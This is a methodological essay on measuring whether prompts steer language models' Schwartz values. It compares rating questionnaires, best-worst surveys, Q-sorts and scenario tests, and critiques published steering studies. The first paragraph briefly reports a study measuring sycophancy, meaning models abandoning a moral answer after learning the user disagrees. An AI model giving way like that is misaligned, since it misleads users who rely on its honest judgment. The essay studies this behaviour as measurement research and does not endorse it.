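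In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) steered 12 models. A prompt to be agreeable strongly raised self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on sycophancy (0.03, p = 0.67), measured by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing that the user disagreed. The prompt may have changed how the models described themselves but not how they behaved. Alternatively, agreeableness and giving way on a moral question may be different things in a model, even though human research links them. The steering method matters too. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), models fine-tuned toward a trait did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire but worse on open-ended answers to situations and on an analysis of their writing style.

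### What counts as a respondent

To apply the matrix to steered values, a researcher has to decide what each row of data represents. The same benevolence prompt can give quite different correlations depending on this choice.

If each respondent is a prompt variant, the data come from one model answering under many biographies or phrasings. The correlation then shows whether the prompts that raise the PVQ score most also produce the most benevolent choices in scenarios. This helps someone choose a prompt for that model, but the result doesn't generalise to other models.

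If each respondent is a model, the correlation between two instruments shows whether the models that respond most to steering on one also do so on the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) treats models as respondents to compare 56 benchmarks. It is hard to find enough models that differ. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Testing the same model repeatedly doesn't add respondents. Contreras ran each model 30 times but weighted the runs so that each model counted once, and estimated that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

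The third option is to vary steering strength, using either the multiplier α on a steering vector or levels like the nine above. This option is the least suited to a correlation. Suppose that as α increases, the PVQ score rises steadily from 4.0 to 5.5 and the share of benevolent choices rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.32. The two would correlate at nearly 1, even though the share of benevolent choices barely changed. Plotting each instrument's score against α would show how much each one changed, along with any strength at which one stops rising.

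Whatever the unit, the score to correlate is usually the shift, which is the steered score minus the unsteered score. Suppose model A goes from 5.2 to 5.6 on PVQ benevolence and model B from 3.9 to 5.5. Their steered scores are almost equal, but their shifts are 0.4 and 1.6. Also, if some models were more benevolent on every test from the start, steered scores would correlate across instruments even if steering did nothing. Using shifts removes these initial differences, provided the steered and unsteered runs use the same biography, item order and answer wording.

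*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that demographic personas moved the models' questionnaire answers in the direction expected for each group, but the shifts in the probabilities the models gave to generated text had no coherent direction.

Shifts have two drawbacks. First, model A started at 5.2 on a scale that ends at 6, so it could rise by at most 0.8 and could not have matched model B's shift of 1.6. Second, subtraction removes only the format effects that are the same before and after the prompt. If the benevolence prompt also makes a model agree with more statements in general, the extra agreement stays in the PVQ shift. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, write an observed change as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error. Here the extra agreement is the method part, and centring the scores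 would remove much of it.

A shift also contains the noise of two measurements. If the scores before and after steering are equally spread and equally reliable, then:

reliability of the shift = (reliability of the scores − correlation between before and after) / (1 − correlation between before and after)

With a reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.70, this gives 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. Shifts on two instruments with those figures could not correlate above 0.67. Averaging over many runs makes scores much more reliable. In Contreras's data, scores from the first 15 runs correlated at least 0.965 with scores from the last 15.

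### Why pooled runs exaggerate agreement

The instruments nearly always correlate strongly across a dataset that combines steered and unsteered runs.

In an invented example, half the runs are steered and half are not. The unsteered runs average 4.0 on PVQ benevolence and make the benevolent choice in 30% of the scenarios. The steered runs average 5.5 and make that choice in 60%. Within each group, the standard deviation is 0.2 on the PVQ and 10 percentage points on the scenarios, and the two scores are uncorrelated.

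In the pooled data the overall means are 4.75 and 0.45, so each group lies 0.75 from the mean on the PVQ and 0.15 on the scenarios. Both distances have the same sign within a group, which creates a covariance:

covariance = 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125

PVQ variance = 0.2² + 0.75² = 0.6025

scenario variance = 0.1² + 0.15² = 0.0325

correlation = 0.1125 / √(0.6025 × 0.0325) ≈ 0.80

The 0.80 does show that both instruments detect the steering, and in the same direction. The group means differ by 7.5 standard deviations on the PVQ and by 3 on the scenarios. The instruments therefore agree if the only question is whether benevolence rose.

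The PVQ and the scenarios don't agree on which steered run is more benevolent. A steered run that scores 5.7 on the PVQ is no more likely to make benevolent choices than one that scores 5.3. A researcher who used the PVQ to pick the best of 20 benevolence prompts would do no better than chance at finding the one that produces the most benevolent choices in the scenarios. The pooled correlation would still be 0.66 even if the two scores were perfectly opposed within each group, so that the highest PVQ score always went with the fewest benevolent choices.

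The remedy is to correlate the scores within the steered group, or the shifts across matched pairs of runs. Both correlations are zero in the invented example. The average shifts, 1.5 points and 0.30, should be reported separately.

The 0.67 between questionnaires and social media updates is a pooled figure of this kind, with nine levels instead of two groups. If the prompted level were the only thing linking the two scores, their correlation would be roughly the product of each score's correlation with the level. For GPT-4o's extraversion, that is 0.98 × 0.83, or 0.81. The average across all five traits and four models is 0.73. The comparison with 0.67 is loose, because the products use rank correlations from the runs that targeted each trait, while the 0.67 covers all 2,250 runs. Even so, the prompts alone could have produced all of the reported agreement. The human figure of 0.38 is a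 poor comparison for the same reason, since those people had not been assigned trait levels. Serapio-García and colleagues released their scores, so anyone could check whether, among the 50 biographies at one level, those with higher questionnaire scores also wrote more extraverted updates.

### A matrix for three targets and three instruments

Suppose a researcher steers 60 models toward benevolence, security and power in separate runs, and scores each model on the PVQ, a best-worst survey and a set of scenarios. Each model has nine shifts, one for each target on each instrument, and each shift is the change in the value targeted in that run. The figures below are invented. B, S and P stand for the three targets, and BW for best-worst. Bold marks the same target on two instruments, and reliabilities are in brackets.

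| | B, PVQ | S, PVQ | P, PVQ | B, BW | S, BW | P, BW | B, scenarios | S, scenarios | P, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, PVQ | (0.85) | | | | | | | | |
| S, PVQ | 0.44 | (0.84) | | | | | | | |
| P, PVQ | 0.45 | 0.43 | (0.86) | | | | | | |
| B, BW | **0.50** | 0.11 | 0.09 | (0.75) | | | | | |
| S, BW | 0.10 | **0.48** | 0.10 | 0.21 | (0.74) | | | | |
| P, BW | 0.08 | 0.10 | **0.52** | 0.20 | 0.22 | (0.76) | | | |
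| B, scenarios | **0.36** | 0.07 | 0.06 | **0.42** | 0.08 | 0.09 | (0.66) | | |
| S, scenarios | 0.06 | **0.30** | 0.07 | 0.07 | **0.37** | 0.08 | 0.26 | (0.63) | |
| P, scenarios | 0.02 | 0.01 | **0.08** | 0.03 | 0.02 | **0.09** | 0.22 | 0.21 | (0.60) |

Across models, the shift produced by a benevolence prompt and the shift produced by a power prompt correlate at 0.45 on the PVQ. Models whose answers closely follow one prompt tend to follow the other too. The correlation can be positive even though the two values are opposed on Schwartz's circle, because the shifts come from separate runs. It measures something like how readily models adopt personas on that questionnaire. On the best-worst survey, the corresponding correlation is only 0.20.

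For benevolence, the PVQ and the scenarios correlate 0.36. This is well above the correlations between benevolence on one instrument and a different target on the other, which are all 0.07 or less. But it is below benevolence's correlations with the other targets within the PVQ (0.44 and 0.45), so it fails the comparison with same-method correlations. A model's benevolence shift on the PVQ predicts its PVQ answers under a different prompt better than it predicts its choices in benevolence scenarios. The best-worst survey passes this comparison, because its benevolence correlation with the scenarios (0.42) is higher than benevolence's correlations with the other targets within the survey (0.20 and 0.21). Sixty models are too few to settle such close comparisons, since the 95% interval around 0.36 would run from about 0.12 to 0.56.

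The results for power show why averaging over targets would be misleading. The two surveys agree more on power than on the other two targets, with a correlation of 0.52, but neither survey correlates much with the scenarios. Unreliability can't explain the weak correlations with the scenarios, because with reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.60, the PVQ and scenario shifts could have correlated up to 0.72. Perhaps some models will describe themselves as status-seeking but won't recommend grabbing control when a scenario calls for a decision. A researcher with only the two surveys would have concluded that power was the best measured of the three targets.

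The matrix also needs to be reported with a table of off-target shifts, because every entry above concerns the value that the researcher steered toward, and with a list of average shifts, because correlations don't depend on them. The 0.08 for power could arise if every model's scenario shift lay between −0.02 and 0.02, which would mean that steering failed on that instrument, or if they all lay between 0.28 and 0.32, which would mean that it worked on every model by about the same amount.

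## Rating scales against best-worst choices

On the PVQ and SVS, a steered model rates one item at a time, so it can raise its benevolence ratings without lowering any others. On a best-worst survey, it picks only the most and least important items in each set. If a prompt raises benevolence a little and universalism a lot, the benevolence rating goes up, but benevolence now ranks below universalism in every set that contains both. The same priorities would then make steering toward benevolence look successful in the ratings but counterproductive in the choices.

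### How the two scores come apart

The best-worst score of an item is:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / number of appearances

The best-worst score runs from −1, for an item the respondent always marks worst, to 1, for an item the respondent always marks best.

Each set produces one best choice and one worst choice, so the survey has equal numbers of each. If each item's worst count is subtracted from its best count, the differences therefore sum to zero across the items. In a balanced design every item appears equally often, so all the differences are divided by the same number and the resulting scores also sum to zero.

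In the invented example below, a model rates four values before and after a benevolence prompt. To calculate the best-worst scores, we assume that the model always picks the value it rates highest in a set as best and the one it rates lowest as worst. Four values make four possible sets of three, and each value appears in three of them.

| Value | Rating before | Rating after | Centred before | Centred after | Best-worst before | Best-worst after |
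|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.8 | 5.2 | 1.125 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Universalism | 4.5 | 5.3 | 0.825 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Security | 3.9 | 4.9 | 0.225 | 0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Power | 1.5 | 1.6 | −2.175 | −2.65 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Benevolence's rating rises by 0.4, but the mean of the four ratings rises by more, from 3.675 to 4.25, so its centred score falls from 1.125 to 0.95. Before the prompt, benevolence is best in all three of its sets, so its best-worst score is 3/3, or 1.00. Afterwards, it is best only in the set without universalism and never worst, so its score is 1/3, or 0.33.

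Security's rating rises by a full point, the largest change in the table, but it overtakes no other value and its best-worst score stays at −0.33. A researcher using only the best-worst survey would therefore miss this off-target shift.

Centred scores and best-worst scores both measure a value's relative importance, but they can disagree. A centred score rises when the value's rating rises relative to the average rating, while a best-worst score rises only when the value overtakes another. Suppose the prompt had lowered security to 2.9 and left power at 1.5, with the other two ratings as in the table. Benevolence's centred score would have risen to 1.475, but its best-worst score would still have fallen to 0.33.

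The drop to 0.33 also depends on a narrow margin, since universalism ends up only 0.1 ahead of benevolence. Real models don't always choose the item they rate higher. If the model chose benevolence over universalism 75% of the time before the prompt and 40% of the time afterwards, the score would fall from 0.83 to 0.60. To detect this smaller drop, a researcher has to repeat each set many times or vary its wording, because a single answer per set makes a near-tie look like a clear preference.

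Best-worst scores can also hit a ceiling, as benevolence did here by starting at 1.00. This may be a common problem, because language models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security and to reject power and achievement, according to the review by Ye and colleagues. Power scores therefore have room to rise across most of the best-worst scale, while benevolence scores may have very little, which would make power look easier to steer.

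Because best-worst scores have a fixed total of zero, a shift in the target value also moves the others. With ten values in a balanced design, a rise of 0.9 in benevolence means that the other nine must fall by 0.1 on average. A small fall in power is therefore partly arithmetic, and only a fall well beyond 0.1 suggests that the model treats power as opposed to benevolence. The fixed total also lowers the correlations between values. If ten scores from the same runs vary equally, their correlations must average −1/9, or about −0.11. This makes it easier for a best-worst survey to pass Campbell and Fiske's comparison with different traits on the same instrument. Centred ratings have the same advantage when every value has the same number of items.

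### Which question each score answers

A raw rating is the right score for some purposes. A developer who worries that a prompt has made a model endorse power will want to know if its power rating rose from 1.5 to 4, even if every other rating rose just as much. Neither a centred score nor a best-worst score would show that increase.

Centred ratings are suited to testing whether steering made benevolence a higher priority, and they retain some information about how much higher. Best-worst scores are better for predicting which of two conflicting values will prevail, but they depend on which values appear in the same set. In the example, benevolence lost only to universalism. It still beat security and power every time, so a survey of only benevolence, security and power would have scored it at 1.00 both before and after steering.

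If a model steered towards benevolence ranks universalism slightly higher, the difference may not matter much, since the two values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. A user asking how to care for an ailing parent would probably get similar advice either way. The advice could be quite different if the model ranked power above benevolence. A best-worst study of steering should therefore report how often the model ranks the target value above each of the others, alongside the overall score.

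### What forced choice removes and what it adds

Reversed items provide the best evidence against taking a model's ratings at face value. A person who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". Didenko and colleagues summarise a test of this by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. In people, average ratings on the two kinds of item correlated negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82. In models they correlated positively, between 0.61 and 0.81, so models that agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

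The same study found that Cronbach's alpha for models was between 0.85 and 0.96 on questionnaires whose items all point the same way, but dropped to zero or below on questionnaires balanced with reversed items. The PVQ and SVS have no reversed items. A model's high alpha on either is therefore weak evidence that the instrument measures a value, and a prompt that makes the model more inclined to agree could raise all ten value scores. Centring the ratings or using a best-worst survey would largely avoid this problem.

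Forced choice can also be more reliable than rating. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers judge how positive 3,207 English words and phrases were. They collected equal numbers of ratings on a nine-point scale and best-worst choices from sets of four terms. Each best-worst choice is efficient because it settles five of the six possible comparisons within its set.

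Kiritchenko and Mohammad then split each set of annotations in half at random and correlated the scores from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst choices reached 0.95 with about 30% of the annotations that ratings needed. The difference was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for ratings.

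The annotators were people judging sentiment, so the result may not carry over to models rating values. Annotators can use a rating scale differently, with one giving a 7 where another gives an 8. Best-worst choices avoid that source of noise, but there is less of it when a single model answers the same survey repeatedly. The result for negated phrases may be more relevant, because it suggests that the two formats differ most when an item is hard to interpret.

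Forced choice has its own errors. Didenko and colleagues quote the survey researcher McClendon, who warned that it "may substitute one type of response effect for another". For example, it can record a preference that the model doesn't have. CDEval, a test of cultural values, offers two options per question. When its developers let GPT-4 answer six items in free text, five of the answers favoured neither side, though six is a very small sample. A two-option format would have recorded a preference every time. A best-worst survey has the same weakness, because it doesn't let the model rate two values as equally important.

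Researchers disagree about how closed formats affect results. According to the same summary, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey choices became almost random after correcting for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural differences grew stronger when models could answer freely, whereas Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open-ended questions. None of these findings compares a rating scale with best-worst choices for the same values, but they do suggest that a best-worst score needs a check for randomness, such as measuring how often the model changes its answer when the options are reordered. Format can also change how values rank. In *STONIC* (2026), universalism ranked second of ten values under one questioning method and ninth under another, though the number of models differed between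 the two.

Models can also favor certain answer letters, but asking for the worst option as well as the best cancels part of this bias. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which an older model, LLaMA-30B, chose answers A, B, C and D 34.6%, 27.3%, 22.3% and 15.8% of the time on a balanced sample of questions. Suppose a model with this bias had no preference among four values, and the same bias affected its choice of the worst. If one value were always listed first, the model would pick it as best about 10 percentage points more often than chance. It would also pick it as worst more often than chance, so the value's best-worst score would be only about 0.05. Shuffling the order within each set would remove the remaining bias.

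### Rating surveys on language models

*Do AI Models Have Values?* (Zhang and Han, 2026) gave the full 57-item SVS to 30 models from ten developers. According to Didenko and colleagues, the models had to reply with only a number, and six of them took the survey in Chinese as well as English. The study collected more than 50,000 answers, or roughly 24 per item for each model and language if they were evenly spread. This much repetition can average out much of the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't remove a tendency to rate everything highly.

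Zhang and Han also report a correlation of 0.67 between contrasts in SVS scores and a "persona vector", a term that usually means a direction in a model's activations associated with a character. This result bears on steering, but it relates the vector only to ratings. Forced choices might correlate with the same vector much more weakly, or not at all.

The persona check in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* used the SVS on steered models. Part of the main experiment told models to assign blame in personal conflicts as a person from one of 19 cultures, and the researchers gave them the SVS under the same instructions, one item at a time. They used 45 of the 57 items to score the seven cultural orientations and ranked the orientations for each persona. They then compared each ranking with human data from the same country, using Kendall's tau:

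tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Seven orientations make 21 pairs. If the persona and the country disagree on one pair, tau is (20 − 1)/21, or about 0.90.

Tau uses only the order of the seven scores, so a persona that raised them all equally would not change the result. In this respect the check works much like a forced choice. But it compares each persona with its own country, and evidence of steering also requires a comparison with the model's ranking when it has no persona. People in different countries rank values in broadly similar ways, so an unsteered model might already match many of them. The paper cautions that the SVS check doesn't establish that the personas behave like people from those cultures.

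Other ways of comparing profiles are more sensitive to rating habits. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compares 20 models with Chinese and American survey respondents, warns that a tendency to rate everything higher or lower can produce spurious differences in cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two profiles match. Cosine similarity can also hide real differences. If one respondent rates three values 4, 3 and 2 and another rates them 2, 3 and 4, their priorities are exactly opposed, but the cosine similarity is 0.86 before centring and −1 after.

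Researchers comparing SVS results across papers also need to check which items each paper used. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) describes a 56-item version that adds spirituality as an eleventh value.

### Sorting 140 statements

A Q-sort forces a choice among a much larger set of items. The respondent sorts statements into columns from least to most important, and each column has a fixed number of places. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, wrote 140 moral statements and assigned each to one of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. Their nine columns run from −4 to +4 and hold 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements. Every respondent's scores sum to zero, as in a balanced best-worst survey, and have the same spread, so habits such as rating everything highly can't affect the result.

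Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted the statements on a screen. The models had a harder task, since each had to list all 140 statements in order of priority, and a script then divided the list into columns. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 unsteered models ten times at each of two temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is), which gave 240 sorts.

The table shows results for five of the models at temperature 0, the least random setting. Repeatability is the average correlation between two sorts by the same model.

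| Model | Repeatability | Similarity to human structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | undefined |

To obtain the last column, Zheng and colleagues found three typical viewpoints among the 35 people and used them to place each statement in a three-dimensional space. Two statements lie close together in this space if they rank similarly within each viewpoint. They built a similar space for each model from the variation among its ten sorts, rotated one space to fit the other and correlated the positions, so a score of 1 would be a perfect match.

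This measure is awkward for steering studies. It compares differences between people with differences between repeated runs of one model, which may have different causes. It also can't be calculated for a model that gives the same sort every time, as Qwen3-32B did, so a benevolence prompt that made a model's priorities completely consistent would leave that model without a similarity score.

A simpler comparison is to correlate each model's average sort with the human viewpoint it most resembles. Across the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. So these models order the statements quite differently from the people in the sample, even when they are perfectly repeatable. A model could also look perfectly repeatable simply by copying out the statements in the order it received them, if that order never changed.

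The most important result for steering is that GPT-5.1's sorts change with the wording of the prompt. Zheng and colleagues rephrased the instructions and ran each version three times. The average sorts from different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Randomness between runs can't explain such low correlations. Given how well single sorts by GPT-5.1 agree, two averages of three sorts each should correlate at about 0.74 if the wording made no difference.

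Steering also changes the wording of the prompt, so if a researcher added a benevolence instruction to GPT-5.1 and its Q-sort changed, much of the change might have come from adding any sentence at all. The study would need a control prompt of similar length that doesn't mention values, and the benevolence instruction would have to produce a larger shift than the control. Ratings need the same control, but the problem may be worse when a model has to order 140 statements in one answer, because small changes in priority can move many statements at once.

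A web search in December 2026 found no study that gave a best-worst value survey to a steered model. Rozen and colleagues came closest. They took their steering instructions from a best-worst survey but scored the models with ratings. The missing experiment would be fairly small. Rotating the 21 five-item sets of the 19-value survey so that every item appears once in each position would take 105 questions. A researcher could give those questions and the 57 PVQ-RR items to the same model with a benevolence prompt, with a control prompt and with neither.

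## A benevolence prompt that raised security instead

In *Value Portrait*, researchers told GPT-4o that it valued benevolence, then had it rate replies to everyday questions on a six-point scale. Its benevolence score rose by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. In a separate study, a benevolence persona raised the PVQ-RR benevolence scores of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family. Because the two studies also used different models, prompts and baselines, the difference in results may not come from the tests.

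### How Value Portrait was built

The researchers started with about 1.1 million questions that people had put to chatbots, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. Filtering and a manual review left 104 questions. GPT-4o then wrote five replies to each, 520 in total.

The researchers first asked GPT-4o for replies that expressed a particular value. They tested 80 of these replies on people, and only nine appealed to people who held the intended value. The "power" reply to someone who felt lonely recommended joining influential circles, which the researchers thought was forced. They then asked for five different points of view instead and used human ratings to determine which values each reply expressed.

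The raters were 681 people recruited online, about 46 per reply. They rated how similar a reply was to their own thoughts, using the six PVQ labels, and then filled in the PVQ-21. A reply counts toward a value if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with the raters' PVQ-21 scores for that value. One benevolence reply concerns a man who made his seven-year-old stepson finish a level of a video game. It suggests letting the boy face the natural consequences of quitting, and its ratings correlated at 0.32 with benevolence and 0.30 with universalism.

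The value labels are quite noisy. With 46 raters, chance produces a correlation beyond 0.3, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. The researchers computed 5,200 correlations between replies and values, so chance could account for roughly 220 of the 549 that passed that threshold. Some results are odd. For example, a reply advising a lonely person to get back in touch with family and old friends correlated 0.49 with achievement, 0.37 with power and −0.34 with benevolence. A model that endorses this warm advice therefore gains points for achievement and power.

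The labels do carry a weak signal, though. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, a follow-up by the same group, derived the labels from four fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest. The remaining raters preferred replies whose labels matched their own PVQ-21 profiles (p = 0.001), but the partial correlation was only 0.06.

To score a model, the researchers have it rate each reply as the human raters did. They use six prompts, made up of three wordings, each with the answer options in both orders. They then average the ratings for each value and centre the scores.

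### What the ten prompts did

The steering prompt gave GPT-4o a profile that named one value and defined it much as Schwartz does. The table shows the shifts relative to GPT-4o without a profile.

| Value in the prompt | Shift on that value | Largest rise | Shift on benevolence | Shift on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.66 | Universalism (0.66) | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Benevolence | 0.11 | Security (1.08) | 0.11 | 1.08 |
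| Conformity | 0.38 | Security (0.45) | −0.03 | 0.45 |
| Tradition | 0.70 | Conformity (0.75) | −0.75 | 0.57 |
| Security | 0.56 | Self-direction (0.84) | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Power | 0.55 | Power (0.55) | −0.86 | 0.47 |
| Achievement | 0.19 | Self-direction (0.63) | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Hedonism | 0.77 | Hedonism (0.77) | −0.89 | −0.06 |
| Stimulation | 0.33 | Hedonism (0.67) | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Self-direction | 0.48 | Self-direction (0.48) | −0.32 | 0.39 |

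Every prompt raised the value it targeted, but only four raised that value more than any other value. Some of the shifts in other values fit Schwartz's circle. For example, the power prompt raised achievement by 0.49 and lowered universalism by 1.10. Other shifts don't fit, such as the security prompt's large effect on self-direction, which is opposite security on the circle.

The benevolence prompt raised security almost twice as much as the security prompt did. It raised benevolence by only 0.11, but that was still the largest rise in benevolence from any of the ten prompts.

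The 0.11 rise in benevolence is too small to interpret by itself. Only 11 of the 104 questions have replies that count toward benevolence. If each supplied one or two such replies, a rise of 0.11 would amount to one or two rating points in total. Unsteered benevolence scores also differed by more than this between versions of GPT-4o, from 0.53 to 0.79. The security shift of 1.08 is much harder to dismiss as noise.

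### The Lancaster personas

Hyland, Newsham and Prince at Lancaster University tested GPT-4o-mini on the 57-item PVQ-RR in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*. The questionnaire splits benevolence into caring and dependability, and security into personal and societal.

They first compared ways of presenting the questionnaire to the unsteered model, running each 300 times. When they sent each item in a separate prompt, Cronbach's alpha was close to zero for all 19 values, including 0.08 for caring and −0.01 for dependability. When they put all 57 items in one prompt, alpha reached their threshold of 0.60 for 16 of the 19 values. It rose to 0.75 for caring but only to 0.34 for dependability.

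Hyland and colleagues concluded that the model needs some surrounding context to reason coherently about values, but there is a simpler explanation. If each item is sent in its own prompt, a "run" is 57 unrelated samples from the same model, and a high answer to one item doesn't predict a high answer to the next. Alpha would be near zero even if the model's average answers were perfectly stable. When all the items share a prompt, the model can keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones, which raises alpha whether or not the model has a stable value.

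The average scores also depended on how the researchers presented the items, which affected security far more than benevolence. Societal security averaged 1.71 when they asked each item separately, 2.79 when they put the items in a single prompt, and 4.28 when they asked them in order within one conversation. Dependability, a benevolence value, stayed between 4.37 and 4.97.

The prompt asked for answers from 1 to 6, but the results table contains a mean of 0.00 and none above 5.00, so the researchers evidently recorded the answers as 0 to 5. With the single prompt, the unsteered model averaged 4.61 for caring and 4.88 for dependability, equivalent to 5.61 and 5.88 on the 1-to-6 scale. The prompt may have contributed to these high scores by asking the model to report the personality its creators wanted it to have.

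For the steering experiment, Hyland and colleagues used the single prompt and gave the model a persona. The benevolence persona was "an individual who values benevolence, characterised by benefaction, benignity, love", and a reverse version described someone who does not value it. They chose the three descriptive words using a dictionary database and a measure of word similarity, which produced some poor choices, such as "moral philosophy" for the hedonism persona.

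The benevolence persona scored higher than a control persona, "a neutral individual", on both caring (t = 54.7) and dependability (t = 35.1). The reverse persona scored lower on both (t = −86.0 and −102.9). These t values are large partly because repeated runs of one model vary little. They show that the differences are real, but not how many points the scores moved.

The paper reports such tests only for each persona's own value, so it has no figure for the benevolence persona's effect on security. The closest evidence is a map that places personas by their full set of scores. The benevolence persona sits near the universalism persona and the reversed power persona, while the security persona is in a different group, with the conformity and tradition personas. This placement matches Schwartz's theory and suggests that the benevolence persona did not mainly raise security.

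### Does GPT-4o misunderstand benevolence?

*Value Portrait* concludes that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. If so, benevolence should stand out from the other values, and a benevolence prompt should fail to raise benevolence on other tests too.

The benevolence prompt isn't very unusual, since six of the ten prompts raised another value more than their own. The same reasoning would therefore imply that GPT-4o misunderstands most of Schwartz's values, including security and achievement. The Lancaster result also counts against this explanation, although it comes from a different model.

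The follow-up study tested understanding more directly by showing seven open models an item and a definition and asking whether the item measured that value. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed items and false alarms. For benevolence, F1 averaged about 0.72 on the PVQ-40 and 0.07 on *Value Portrait*. The *Value Portrait* score is low partly because so few of its replies count toward benevolence. But a separate check, using a program that compares the meanings of texts, found a similar gap. The program matched 78% of PVQ-40 items to the correct one of ten definitions, but only 11% of *Value Portrait* replies, about the same as guessing.

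These models seem to interpret benevolence correctly in a questionnaire but can't predict which replies appeal to people who score high on that value. This might be because they don't capture how benevolent people think, but it might equally be because the labels are noisy, in which case no model could do well. The 80 trial replies are ambiguous in the same way. GPT-4o missed the intended value in 71 of them, but that count relies on correlations from small groups of raters.

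### Ceilings

The benevolence score may have risen so little because GPT-4o's ratings were already near the top of the scale. Benevolence scored highest of the ten values in all three dated versions of GPT-4o that *Value Portrait* tested.

However, the benevolence score probably had room to rise. The published value scores are centred, but the benchmark also reports uncentred personality scores from the same pool of replies, and GPT-4o's are between 3.3 and 4.1. If GPT-4o's average over all replies was in that range, its uncentred benevolence score was roughly 4.0 to 4.8 out of 6. A thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a centred score of 0.95, so higher scores were possible. If a ceiling were limiting the scores, values that started high should have risen least, but universalism started fairly high and rose by 0.66, while achievement started near the bottom and rose by 0.19. A ceiling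 on benevolence also wouldn't explain why security rose.

The ceiling is a much more serious problem on the PVQ. In the Lancaster study, the unsteered model could have risen by at most 0.39 on caring and 0.12 on dependability. The follow-up study gave the PVQ-40 to eight unsteered open models, and two Qwen3 models averaged 6.00 on benevolence, the maximum. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 5.62, Gemma3-27B 5.00 and GPT-OSS-20B 4.00. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 2.12 because it rated nearly everything low. The same prompt could therefore produce a raw shift of nearly four points in one model and none in another, regardless of how it affected their priorities.

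Centring helps only in part. The smaller Qwen3 model gave benevolence and four other values the maximum score of 6.00. A benevolence prompt couldn't raise that score, but it could still raise centred benevolence by lowering the other four. When a model starts near the top, the reverse persona is also useful for checking whether the instrument can register a change at all, though not whether the forward prompt had any effect.

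### Shared replies and centring

Many *Value Portrait* replies count toward more than one value. If some count toward both benevolence and security, a benevolence prompt could raise the security score just by making the model rate those replies higher.

But shared replies would have raised benevolence as well. For security to rise by 1.08 and benevolence by only 0.11, the model's ratings of the remaining benevolence replies would have had to fall, or its ratings of the unshared security replies would have had to rise for some other reason. Sharing should also work in both directions, yet the security prompt did not change benevolence (0.00). Sharing is also uncommon between distant values. The researchers found 154 cases in which a reply correlated with two values in the same direction, and in 84% of them the values were one or two steps apart on the circle. Benevolence and security are further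 apart than most of these pairs.

Replies that count toward two opposed values could still have held benevolence down. One reply tells a man who does most of the cooking that his wife should respect his comfort level or cook more herself. It counts toward both power (0.35) and benevolence (0.32). A model told to care about those close to it might well favor this reply less, which would lower its benevolence score. There are so few benevolence replies that two or three like this would noticeably affect the score.

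Centring can be ruled out as the cause of the reversal. If *m* is the change in the model's average rating over all replies, then:

raw shift on benevolence = 0.11 + *m*

raw shift on security = 1.08 + *m*

The security and benevolence shifts differ by 0.97 whatever *m* is. Centring could have made the benevolence shift look smaller or larger than it was, but it couldn't have made the security shift exceed it.

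### The effect of having any profile

In the same paper, the researchers also gave GPT-4o 25 demographic profiles in the same format, covering gender, age, race, religion, income, education and politics. These profiles can serve as a control, although the researchers didn't use them for this purpose. Some profiles, such as the left-wing and right-wing ones, suggest values, but none tells the model to care more or less about other people.

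All 25 prompts lowered benevolence, by an average of 0.45, and raised security, by an average of 0.33. Even "Your gender is female" lowered benevolence by 0.36 and raised security by 0.24. Perhaps the unsteered model answers as a helpful assistant who puts benevolence first, and any human profile partly replaces that character.

The benevolence prompt raised benevolence by 0.56 (0.11 + 0.45) and security by 0.75 (1.08 − 0.33) relative to the demographic average. The choice of baseline explains most of the apparent failure to raise benevolence, but less of the rise in security, which is still the larger shift.

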